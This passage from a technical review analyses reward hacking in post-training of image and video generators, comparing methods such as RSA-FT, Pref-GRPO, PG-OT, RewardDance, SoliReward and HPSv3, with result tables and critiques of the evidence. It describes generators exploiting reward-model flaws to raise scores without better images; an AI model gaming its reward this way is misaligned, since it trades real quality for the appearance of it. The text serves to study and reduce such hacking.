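Suppose two images both score 0.30, but the gradient has length 2 for one and 10 for the other. With $\rho = 0.01$, their new scores are about 0.28 and 0.20, so the image with the steeper gradient loses about a third of its score. This adjustment doesn't require retraining the reward model.

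RSA-FT also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, calculates the training gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that still produce high-scoring images when changed slightly. Kim and Sim found that each perturbation helped on its own and that using both helped most.

The table shows part of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with HPSv2 as the training reward in every run. AlignProp is another method that sends the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps.

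| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone raised the HPS score but pushed PickScore below the original model's, a mild sign of hacking. With RSA-FT, all three scores rose well above the original's.

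Oddly, the HPS score rose too, by 7 points, and HPSv2.1 was higher with RSA-FT in every comparison that Kim and Sim tabulated. If ordinary training had been gaining reward by climbing steep, worthless peaks, keeping the generator off them should have lowered the score it was trained on, or at least slowed its rise. RSA-FT apparently makes the optimisation work better in general, so some of the held-out improvement may have nothing to do with hacking. Comparing runs stopped at the same HPS score would help to separate the effect of better optimisation from that of reduced hacking.

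The gains were much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model. On one test set, PickScore was 22.40 for the original model, 22.37 after ReFL and 22.41 after ReFL with RSA-FT. Kim and Sim asked 17 people to compare images from different versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL, two of the larger generators they tested. The evaluators preferred the RSA-FT version for its looks in 57% to 65% of comparisons and for its match to the prompt in 57% to 68%. Kim and Sim describe this study as too small for definite conclusions.

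### Small differences that normalisation makes large

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, images with nearly tied scores can get the same advantages as images with widely spaced ones. Scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, whose gaps are a hundred times larger.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and trace hacking to it. They write $\Delta r_i$ for an image's score minus the group mean and $\sigma_r$ for the group's standard deviation. If we leave out clipping and the KL penalty, and treat $\sigma_r$ as a constant, the update from one prompt is

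$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\mathbb{E}_{i,t}\big[\Delta r_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho_t^i(\theta)\big]$$

where the average runs over the images $i$ in the group and the denoising steps $t$, and $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability under the generator that made the image. The factor $1/\sigma_r$ is the problem. A prompt for which the reward model can hardly tell the images apart gets as much weight as one with a clear winner.

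A small gap can still be meaningful, though, depending on its size relative to the reward model's error. Multiplying every score by 100 would widen the gaps without changing the advantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. Normalising helps when the noise is small compared with the true differences, and does harm when the rewards are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiments on language models, removing the division improved both quality and diversity with a Bradley-Terry style reward, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

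There is similar evidence for images. *GARDO* (2025) reports that simply leaving out the standard deviation also reduces reward hacking. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, go further. They first show that, on average, the division turns the advantage into a biased estimate of the true one, inflated wherever the spread is small. Their method, SLAS, then raises each difference to a power:

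$$\tilde A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,\lvert\Delta r_i\rvert^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, for example, a lead ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so small leads count for almost nothing. SLAS also divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts, to keep the updates at a workable size.

Sun and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. On the GenEval benchmark, the original model scored 0.66, the model trained with DanceGRPO 0.54 and the model trained with SLAS 0.67. SLAS also reached a higher HPS score than DanceGRPO, so it didn't avoid the drop in GenEval score just by training less. But the SLAS model still did worse than the original on GenEval's counting task, scoring 0.64 against 0.74. On a separate benchmark with long prompts, it scored 68.3 overall, above DanceGRPO's 65.7 but below the original's 69.2.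 Sun and colleagues suspect that the drop on long prompts came from the short prompts in their training data.

Removing the division by the standard deviation can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained small language models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of correctly formatted answers, averaged over five runs, was 76% with ordinary GRPO and 0% without the division. Without it, a model can apparently fail to learn from one of its rewards. This experiment used text and two very different rewards, but image training often combines rewards too.

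It's also unclear how many image generators have trained with this flaw. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code subtracts each prompt's mean score but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A prompt with nearly tied images then gets small advantages, unless scores are equally close across the batch. If a run used that code unchanged and still showed hacking, amplification within single prompts can't explain it. Wang and colleagues trained their comparison models with Flow-GRPO, although the formula they give divides by the spread within each prompt's group.

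### Do win rates solve the problem?

Wang and colleagues' repair is to stop using scores. Pref-GRPO shows each pair of images in a group to a model that picks the better one, and then uses each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}(x^i \succ x^j)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if image $i$ beats image $j$ and 0 otherwise. Eight images per prompt make 28 pairs. *GARDO* criticizes the amount of computation this requires, but Wang and colleagues measured a modest increase in the time to compute rewards, from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. For groups of 16, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

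Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev in three separate runs. One used scores from HPSv2 and another used scores from UnifiedReward, both of which rate one image at a time. The third, Pref-GRPO, used win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, which compares images in pairs. The HPSv2 run collapsed into oversaturated images at around step 160, while its score was still rising, and the UnifiedReward run drifted towards unnaturally dark ones. The sample images from Pref-GRPO showed neither problem. The table adds a fourth run, which converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. UniGenBench is the team's own benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether an image meets specific requirements of its prompt.

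| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

The HPSv2 run scored higher than the original on both PickScore and ImageReward, despite the oversaturation. Pref-GRPO's small lead on those two scores is therefore weak evidence that it avoids hacking. UniGenBench and GenEval scores, which both fell for the HPSv2 run, are more useful evidence. In a check on 400 examples, Gemini's UniGenBench verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

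The converted run matters most because it changes the form of the reward but keeps the same scorer. On UniGenBench it gained 0.7 points over ordinary scores. Switching to the pairwise model added another 5.1, so most of Pref-GRPO's advantage on this measure came from changing the scorer. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that comparing images is the main stabilising factor, citing sample images in which the conversion greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures. They may well be right, since a benchmark of prompt-following may not measure darkness, but their evidence is a set of images without human ratings.

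It isn't obvious from the arithmetic why win rates should help, because Pref-GRPO normalises them in the same way as scores. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising them gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are the same advantages that the scores from 0.281 to 0.284 produced. If win rates are computed from scores, even a gap of one millionth counts as a full win.

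With only two images per prompt, it makes no difference whether the rewards are scores or win rates. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalisation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so one image gets +1 and the other −1.

In larger groups, win rates limit the effect of a single extreme score. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven others that are nearly tied, ordinary normalisation gives it an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates, the top image in a consistent ranking gets 1.53. Training therefore pushes the generator less strongly towards an exploit with an extreme score. This could explain why the converted run drifted less, although nobody seems to have checked whether such outliers were common in the original run.

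A pairwise judge may also give inconsistent verdicts when images are nearly the same, and that inconsistency is useful information. If it chooses at random for each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight, the win rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ranking. The smaller spread shows that the judge couldn't tell the images apart. But normalisation rescales both groups to a standard deviation of 1, so the group with random verdicts gets as much weight as the consistently ranked one. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the difference, and would combine Pref-GRPO with the repair that *GARDO* recommends.

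Wang and colleagues tested their method with noise by reversing 10% of the judge's verdicts at random. The UniGenBench result fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the runs trained on scores. But random reversals tend to cancel out over many updates, while reward hacking depends on errors that consistently favor the same traits. For example, a judge that always prefers the glossier of two images would give glossy images high win rates throughout training.

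### A different ceiling for every prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* starts from the observation that images for some prompts can earn higher scores than images for others. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to strong colours. Among pictures that follow the prompt and look right, the highest score might be 0.32 for a tropical sunset and 0.25 for a grey wall. A generator can only raise the wall's score to 0.32 by adding something that the prompt didn't ask for or that looks wrong.

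The paper calls the highest score that an acceptable image can reach the upper bound for that prompt. Its definition of a hacked image is one that exceeds this bound on at least one reward while people rate it below every acceptable image. As evidence that bounds differ, it shows the scores of 50 images for each of 20 prompts under a reward called ICT, which measures how well an image matches its text. The ranges are clearly different. The paper then argues that common methods aim every prompt at the same target $C$ by minimising

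$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where $R_k$ is the $k$-th reward and $w_k$ its weight. For a prompt whose ceiling is below $C$, it says, this pushes the generator into exploits.

This isn't quite right as an account of the training. $C$ is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient, and the generator gets the same updates whether $C$ is 1 or 1,000. The height of the target therefore can't cause hacking. The problem is that this loss has no stopping point. Once the grey wall reaches 0.25, the score can rise further only through errors, and training continues to push it up. Prompts also reach their ceilings at different times, so ending the whole run early will be too late for some and too soon for others.

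GRPO has the same weakness without any explicit target. It already subtracts each prompt's mean score, which corrects for sunsets scoring higher than walls. But even if every image in a group is at the ceiling, the one with the highest score still gets a positive advantage.

With a squared loss $(b_i - R)^2$, where $b_i$ is the bound for prompt $i$, the push on the score $R$ shrinks as $R$ approaches $b_i$ and reverses beyond it. The proposed method, PG-OT, applies a similar principle to several rewards at once. Before training, it generates 50 images for each prompt and keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on one. During training, it uses optimal transport to pair the rewards of new images with points on this frontier so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. The gradient of this distance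 trains the generator.

PG-OT also has GPT-4o check sample images for signs of collapse every 100 steps. If GPT-4o finds any, it removes the reward it judges responsible, and training resumes from an earlier checkpoint. Once only reliable rewards remain, PG-OT replaces the fixed frontiers with targets taken from the best images in the current batch, so that the targets can rise.

Ten annotators compared PG-OT's images with those of other versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT's images to the original model's 76% of the time, to those from ordinary training on a weighted sum of the same four rewards 80% of the time, and to those from training on one strong reward, HP, 61% of the time. The full method evidently works, but these figures don't show how much the ceilings contribute.

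One comparison run used only a squared loss with a separate bound for each reward and prompt. Of its images, 10.8% beat the original on all four rewards and 6.7% were worse on all four. The weighted sums, which had no bounds, did better on both measures, at 12.4% to 13.4% and 2.6% to 3.7%. Fixed frontiers with optimal transport but without GPT-4o's checks did no better than the separate bounds, at 7.4% and 7.2%. Adding the checks changed these figures to 14.9% and 4.3%, and the complete method reached 17.1% and 2.4%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from discarding rewards and going back to earlier checkpoints. People may still have preferred the separate-bounds run to the weighted sum, since PG-OT beat it less often (69% compared with 80%), but no annotators compared those two runs directly.

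The bounds are also questionable because the paper estimates each one from the highest-scoring images among 50, which selects for scoring errors as well as quality. If the images were all equally good, as in the earlier example, the top score would be too high by about 2.25 standard deviations. A frontier made this way can include overrated images, and PG-OT would then train the generator to match them.

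The paper's other claim, that generators exploit weak reward models first, fits the selection account. In tests, CLIP agreed with human preferences 60% of the time, HPS 73%, ICT 88% and HP 88%. During training, GPT-4o removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and never removed ICT or HP. The two weaker models were therefore removed first, but HPS was removed 400 steps before CLIP despite being more accurate. The comparison also favours ICT and HP, because the same researchers built both models and one of the two test sets. GPT-4o was also given a description of the damage each reward typically causes, which may have influenced which one it chose to remove.

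### Training without the reward model's gradient

Selection requires only scores, and Xu and colleagues' best-of-64 test involved no training. The normalisation problem doesn't depend on the reward model's gradient either. It affects group-relative methods but not ReFL or DRaFT, which don't compute group advantages. The lack of a stopping point affects both families of methods. PG-OT's fix relies on the gradient, but a simpler fix wouldn't need it. A GRPO run could cap each score at its prompt's bound, so that images above the bound tie and none of them gains an advantage over another.

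A direction in which the score rises steeply is hard to find without the gradient. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and nudging them all in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 1/900 as much as an equally large nudge along the gradient. This comparison somewhat overstates the safety of GRPO, because its images differ in ways that the generator can produce rather than by random pixel noise, and selection over many updates can still climb a steep slope gradually. Kim and Sim tested RSA-FT only on methods that use the gradient, and leave reinforcement learning to future work. They mention that averaging the reward over random noise could also smooth it, which would need only extra scores.

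Training without the preference model's gradient therefore makes one kind of exploit harder to find, but not the others. Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run used only the model's scores, and its images still collapsed by about step 160.

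## Is a scoring head easier to exploit than a score read from token probabilities?

A reward model that makes fewer recurring errors should be harder to hack. The suspicion that scoring heads make more of these errors comes largely from RewardDance, which Wu and colleagues at ByteDance introduced in September 2025.

### The case against heads

A scoring head outputs a number instead of a word, and its weights usually start at random values. Wu and colleagues argue that this mismatch with pretraining keeps the reward model from using much of what it learned there, and limits the gains from a larger model or fuller instructions.

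RewardDance instead asks the model whether the candidate image $x_2$ is better than a reference image $x_1$. With $y$ for the prompt and $i$ for an instruction that lists the criteria, the reward is the probability of "yes":

$$r_\theta(x_1,x_2,y,i) = P_\theta(\text{"yes"}\mid x_1,x_2,y,i)$$

Before reinforcement learning starts, the generator makes several images for each prompt, RewardDance compares them in pairs, and a top-ranked image becomes the reference. Training then uses ReFL, which follows the gradient of this probability.

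To show that heads are easier to exploit, Wu and colleagues trained a generator with each of two 2-billion-parameter reward models, one with a scoring head and one with a "yes" score. The reward from the "yes" score rose in what they consider a healthier way and kept a larger variance. They interpret the larger variance as a sign that the generator was still exploring and hadn't collapsed onto a few high-scoring patterns.

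RewardDance then scaled the "yes" version from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and used it to train three generators: FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0 for images, and Seedance 1.0 for video. Human evaluators scored the images out of 100 by checking whether the key elements of 240 prompts appeared. For video, the figure is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained generator minus the share in which they preferred the untrained one. The accuracy column shows how often the reward model agreed with human choices on pairs from older public datasets that weren't in its training data.

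| Reward model size | Accuracy on outside data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | Seedance 1.0 (text-to-video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28% |
| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32% |
| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41% |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49% |

These are real gains by human judgement, and they also appear on GenEval, where training with RewardDance raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.66 to 0.75, whereas DanceGRPO training on HPS-type rewards had lowered it. But every reward model in the table reads its score from token probabilities, so the table shows that large models of this kind work well, but not how a scoring head of the same size would have done.

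### What the variance comparison leaves open

Reward variance is only an indirect sign of hacking, and it is especially hard to use when comparing a scoring head with a token probability. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, but a head's score has no such limits. The two standard deviations are comparable only after both scores are put on a common scale.

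The variance of a "yes" score can also shrink because training is going well. If $z$ is the log-odds of "yes", the reward is $P=\sigma(z)$ and changes with $z$ at the rate $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99. If the generator's images come to beat their references nearly every time, the rewards cluster just below 1 and their variance almost disappears. The generator would then look collapsed by Wu and colleagues' criterion.

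The same flattening may be a genuine safeguard, though. At $P=0.99$, ReFL gets about a twenty-fifth of the push that it gets at 0.5, so training slows down once an image clearly beats its reference. An ordinary head score never flattens in this way. But a head could, if developers used

$$\sigma\big(r(x)-r(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

as the reward, which is just the Bradley-Terry probability that the image beats the reference. The safeguard would come from the reference and the ceiling, whichever way the model produces its score.

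The two 2B models may also have differed in their input. Wu and colleagues match them on size, but they describe the head approach as scoring one image at a time, while their main "yes" model compares the image with a reference. If the 2B models followed that pattern, the comparison changed both the scoring method and whether the model saw a reference.

Their test at 8 billion parameters separates the two changes, and human evaluators judged the results:

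| 8B reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Head, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| "Yes" score, one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| "Yes" score, image and reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Replacing the head with a "yes" score added 0.8 points for FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 for Seedream. Adding the reference image gave 1.4 and 0.6 points, about twice as much. The choice of reference made a bigger difference, with Seedream scoring 83.6 with the best two of 16 images as references and 80.6 with the worst two.

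The gains from the "yes" score are small enough to be noise. If each of the 240 prompts counted as right or wrong, a score near 81 would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The real error is probably smaller, since evaluators scored several elements per prompt and every model had the same prompts, but a gain of 0.3 points is still very small. Both generators' scores did move in the same direction.

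Model size seems to matter more than the form of the output, at least for Seedream. It scored 80.7 with the 8B head, compared with 75.3 with the 2B "yes" model and 79.5 with the 4B one, even though the smaller models also had a reference image. For FLUX.1-dev, the 8B head did only about as well as the 1B "yes" model with references, so the "yes" score and reference together apparently made up for having about seven billion fewer parameters.

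None of these human scores measures hacking directly. Evaluators checked whether the picture contained the requested things, so an oversaturated, over-rendered image of the right objects could still get full marks. Human ratings that fell late in a run while the reward kept rising would show that a scoring head is more exploitable, but Wu and colleagues report only one human score for each reward model, so readers can't check whether this happened.

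### How different are the two scores?

The mismatch argument makes a head sound foreign to a language model, but the model's own last layer is very similar. Let $h$ be the feature vector at the position where the answer comes next. The model multiplies $h$ by a learned vector $u_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities. If we consider only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is

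$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})} = \sigma\big((u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})\cdot h\big)$$

A one-layer head computes $w\cdot h+b$ from the model's features $h$. The "yes" score has the same form, but its weights come from pretraining and its output passes through a squashing function. Pretrained weights are probably a better starting point than random ones, especially when there are few votes to learn from. With hundreds of thousands of votes, fine-tuning can reshape the features to suit either version, and the difference may fade.

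In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this with video reward models. They compared four ways of getting a score from vision-language models in the InternVL3 family. The first applied a linear layer to the last token's features. The second used the "yes" output, as in RewardDance. The third added a special token to the input and applied a linear layer to the features at its position. The fourth, their own design, HPQA, also ends in a scoring head. They trained separate reward models for two tasks. One was detecting deformed bodies and broken physics, and the other was judging whether a video matches its prompt. "New" in the table means videos from generators that didn't appear in the training data.

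| Way of producing the score | Deformity and physics: held-out | Deformity and physics: new | Prompt match: held-out | Prompt match: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on last token | 74.7% | 78.7% | 72.4% | 31.9% |
| "Yes" output | 75.4% | 78.5% | 71.6% | 31.4% |
| Linear head on special token | 75.9% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 58.4% |
| HPQA | 78.5% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 60.3% |

The linear head and the "yes" output are within a point of each other in every column, and both fail on prompt matching for new videos. Their accuracy there is far below 50% because they gave many videos exactly the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking. The head on a special token avoided this failure. Where in the network the score came from mattered, but tying the score to a word gave no advantage over a plain number.

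The failure also depended on the underlying model. With Qwen2-VL-2B, the "yes" output reached 55.3% on new videos for prompt matching and didn't collapse. With the slightly larger Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same output collapsed on both tasks, to 27.7% and 40.8%.

Hong and colleagues class ORM, the vision-language reward in their experiments, as a token-probability scorer, like RewardDance. A generator trained on ORM still produced deformed objects while its ORM score rose, so reading the score from token probabilities doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking. This is weak evidence about whether scoring heads are easier to exploit, because no one trained a version of ORM with a head for comparison. Despite the deformed objects, ORM training improved realism by GPT-4o's ratings, from 0.355 to 0.475 for the smaller generator and from 0.547 to 0.580 for the larger one.

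A more useful comparison is between ORM and ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' artifact detector, which also scores images from token probabilities. They asked an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used the probability of "no" as the reward. They used about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of the question automatically, without retraining the model. The refined question included instructions to look for things like irregular lighting and blending errors and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

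ORM ranked only 39 of the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images correctly, while ArtifactReward ranked 161 correctly and tied on two. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS as a second reward, GPT-4o's realism rating for the smaller generator rose from 0.452 to 0.576. Two scorers that both output a word probability can therefore miss very different flaws, depending on what they were built to detect.

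### An adapter over several layers, and a loss with ties

Lian and colleagues kept the scalar score and changed what feeds it. Their adapter, Hierarchical Progressive Query Attention (HPQA), collects features from several layers of the vision-language model instead of only the last one. It starts from a learned vector $q^{(0)}$, called a query, and lets it attend to the features $H_{l_1}$ at the first chosen layer, which means taking a weighted average of the features most relevant to the query. The result becomes the query for the next chosen layer, and so on:

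$$q^{(i)} = \mathrm{Attention}\big(q^{(i-1)},\,H_{l_i}\big), \qquad r = \mathrm{Head}\big(q^{(N)}+o\big)$$

Here $o$ is a separate summary of the last layer. Earlier layers are included because they may keep details, such as a warped hand, that the last layer loses in representing the overall meaning. Using four or five layers generally worked best.

Their second change is to the loss. Annotators marked each video pass or fail on each criterion and agreed 77% of the time, versus 55% when they compared two videos. Lian and colleagues then paired passing videos with failing ones, often from different prompts. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on such pairs pushes the scores of passing videos above those of failing ones but doesn't limit how far apart two passing videos can score. A reward model might score one good video at 3 and another at 9 because the second has some irrelevant feature that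 often goes with passing, and a generator would then learn to produce that feature.

The win-tie loss adds pairs of two passing videos and treats them as ties. With $\Delta r$ for the difference in scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2. Training therefore pulls the scores of good videos together. Two failing videos never form a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. When Lian and colleagues added such pairs anyway, the trained generator did worse.

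They tested both changes by training a generator, HunyuanVideo, with DanceGRPO. Because they trained both the "yes" score and the head with each loss, this is the most direct comparison available between the two. They measured the results with the Human Fidelity score from the automatic benchmark VBench-2.0, which checks anatomy, clothing and whether a person's identity stays the same. The original generator scored 0.843.

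| Reward model | Bradley-Terry loss | Win-tie loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" score | 0.867 | 0.886 |
| HPQA, which ends in a head | 0.869 | 0.900 |

The loss mattered more than how the model produces its score, and the scoring head did at least as well overall as the "yes" score. Switching from the ordinary loss to the win-tie loss added 0.020 for the "yes" score and 0.031 for HPQA. Switching from the "yes" score to HPQA's head added 0.003 with the ordinary loss and 0.014 with the win-tie loss. HPQA's lead with the win-tie loss comes entirely from identity stability, where it scored 0.860 against 0.801. The "yes" score was better on anatomy, at 0.931 against 0.916.

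The reward models trained with the two losses had nearly the same accuracy, 77.6% and 78.3%, which is a reason not to judge a reward model by accuracy alone. Lian and colleagues found further evidence of this when they added another loss to their own model, similar to one used in the version of RewardDance that scores one image at a time. That loss trains the model to say "yes" to the preferred image and "no" to the other. Accuracy hardly changed, but the trained generator's fidelity score fell from 0.900 to 0.883.

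DanceGRPO divides by the spread of each group's scores, so squeezing the scores of good videos together shouldn't help by itself. The benefit must come from a change in the pattern of scores, most likely fewer outliers. Lian and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since the top-ranked videos in a group got smaller advantages with the win-tie loss.

By Lian and colleagues' own test, developers should also limit the win-tie loss to criteria where two outputs that both pass have essentially the same quality, such as whether a hand has five fingers. It would be hard to justify for overall preference, because two good pictures are rarely equally good. No one has collected human ratings of these trained generators, so the evidence that hacking decreased consists of benchmark scores and sample videos.

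### Allowing for uncertain votes

*HPSv3* keeps the head but has it output two numbers for each image, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The score is then a normal distribution instead of a single value, and the predicted chance of preferring one image is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions. For independent scores, a standard approximation to that average is

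$$P(x_1\succ x_2)\approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+\pi(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/8}}\right)$$

If the mean scores differ by 2 and there is no uncertainty, the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the first image. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction drops to about 73%. If the annotator then picks the other image, perhaps by mistake, the loss is 1.30 instead of 2.13, so doubtful votes distort the scores less.

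With everything else fixed, this loss raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on PickScore's. Nobody has tested the loss on its own by training a generator. The DanceGRPO runs trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations and compared HPSv3 with three older reward models that differ from it in data, size and architecture. The only evidence from these runs is a set of sample images, in which the HPSv2 run added pointless accessories, stray objects and decorative lights more often than the HPSv3 run.

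The loss also affects only how the reward model learns from votes, so a generator trained on $\mu$ alone still receives the full reward for an image whose score is very uncertain.

### Telling the head how far training has gone

*HPSv3++*, a successor built on Qwen3-VL-8B, tries to deal with the shift in the generator's output during training by giving the head two extra inputs, so that the score becomes $r(x,y\mid c,t)$. A small added network estimates the generator's capability, $c$, from the images, and $t$ is how far the reinforcement learning has progressed. Both inputs rescale and shift the features inside the head, so the same image can get a different score late in training than at the start.

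Images for one prompt become more alike as training goes on. In one example, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82. HPSv3++ is therefore trained to spread its scores out, and to spread them more for later steps and stronger generators. In the same example, its standard deviation rose from 1.23 to 2.67. SoliReward is instead trained to bring the scores of good samples closer together.

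Widening the scores shouldn't help by itself, for the same reason that narrowing them shouldn't. Any benefit has to come from ranking the images better. Training a reward model to widen its scores also makes reward variance useless as a sign of hacking, because the variance will stay high by design.

There is some evidence that the second stage of training, which added the conditioning and the extra losses, improved ranking. Accuracy on HPSv3's test set rose from 76.5% to 86.7%, but some of that gain could come from recognising the stronger generator. The test set compares images from different generators, and the second stage included a ranking loss on images from generators of different strength. Recognising the generator doesn't help in post-training, where all the images come from one generator. But accuracy also improved on pairs from a single generator, Qwen-Image, from 74.7% to 79.1%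 for looks and from 79.8% to 88.1% for following the prompt.

Matched Flow-GRPO runs on three generators compared HPSv3++ with HPSv3 as the reward. On FLUX.1-dev, 500 steps of training lowered the GenEval score from 0.870 to 0.825 with HPSv3 but raised it to 0.903 with HPSv3++. But CLIPScore, another measure of how well an image matches its prompt, fell further with HPSv3++ (from 0.271 to 0.246) than with HPSv3 (to 0.263). On SDXL, GenEval fell with both rewards, though less with HPSv3++.

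Twelve annotators compared images from the two Qwen-Image runs for 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The published examples come from step 300, when that run's GenEval score was at its peak and its CLIPScore had not yet dropped. By step 500, CLIPScore had fallen from 0.281 to 0.261. If the annotators also saw images from step 300, the study missed the stage when hacking was most likely. The HPSv3++ paper says that both rewards become more prone to hacking under aggressive training settings. The two reward models also differ in data and underlying model, so none of these runs isolates the effect of the conditioning.

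### How much of the weakness belongs to the head?

When researchers changed only how the score is produced and then trained a generator, the effect was small and varied in direction. The "yes" score beat the head by 0.3 and 0.8 points out of 100 in Wu and colleagues' test, but lost narrowly to HPQA in Lian and colleagues' test. HPQA is more elaborate than a single linear layer, so the second result doesn't rule out a weakness in simple heads, but it does show that a scalar output isn't what makes a reward model weak.

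Model size has a larger effect, including for models with scoring heads. With a head, HPSv3 scored 66.3% accuracy on its own test set at 2 billion parameters and 76.9% at 7 billion. HPQA's accuracy on deformity and physics in new videos rose from 77.7% at 1 billion parameters to 81.4% at 8 billion, then levelled off at 81.7% at 14 billion. These results count against the claim that a head prevents a reward model from benefiting from scale. It is unknown whether a 26-billion-parameter model with a head would train a generator as well as RewardDance does at that size.

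The training data seem to matter about as much as size. HPSv3's design reached only 66.6% on the same test set when trained on the older HPDv2 votes. Part of that gap comes from training on data like the test data. On the older datasets' own test sets, the full HPSv3 mixture beat training on the matching data by only 1.3 to 3.1 points. These figures measure accuracy, but reward models with nearly equal accuracy can train noticeably different generators, as Lian and colleagues' two losses show. No experiment has changed only the votes and then measured hacking.

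A fair test would build a scoring head and a "yes" score with the same model, votes, loss and reference images, train a generator on each until quality fell, and have people rate the images throughout. Until someone runs it, the claim that heads are easier to exploit remains a plausible guess. Developers choosing what to fix first have better evidence for starting with the loss, the reference images or the model's size.

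## Does a reward model that reasons before scoring resist exploitation?

Scoring heads and "yes" probabilities both turn an image directly into a number. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *RationalRewards* that writing an assessment before scoring protects a reward model against hacking. In their view, a bias can raise a single unexplained number even if the picture is no better. If the model first has to justify its score on several separate points, a higher score should require a visible improvement in the image.

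### Where the critiques come from

Votes come without reasons, so Wang and colleagues get the reasons from a larger "teacher" model, Qwen3-VL-32B, in three phases.

First, the teacher receives a prompt, two images and the human vote, and writes a critique that explains the vote. It scores each image from 1 to 4 on faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, and the rendering of any text. For edited images, it also scores how well the unedited parts were preserved. The teacher then rereads its critique without the vote and names the preferred image. Critiques that lead to the wrong answer are discarded, which leaves about 72%. Finally, a smaller student model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write the remaining critiques without access to the vote.

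Training a generator requires a score for each individual image, which a comparison doesn't provide. The teacher therefore also assesses each image separately, using the earlier critique as a hint, and the student learns from these assessments too.

The three phases correspond to parts of a lower bound on the student's probability of predicting the vote. Write $x$ for the prompt and images, $y$ for the vote and $z$ for the critique. Then

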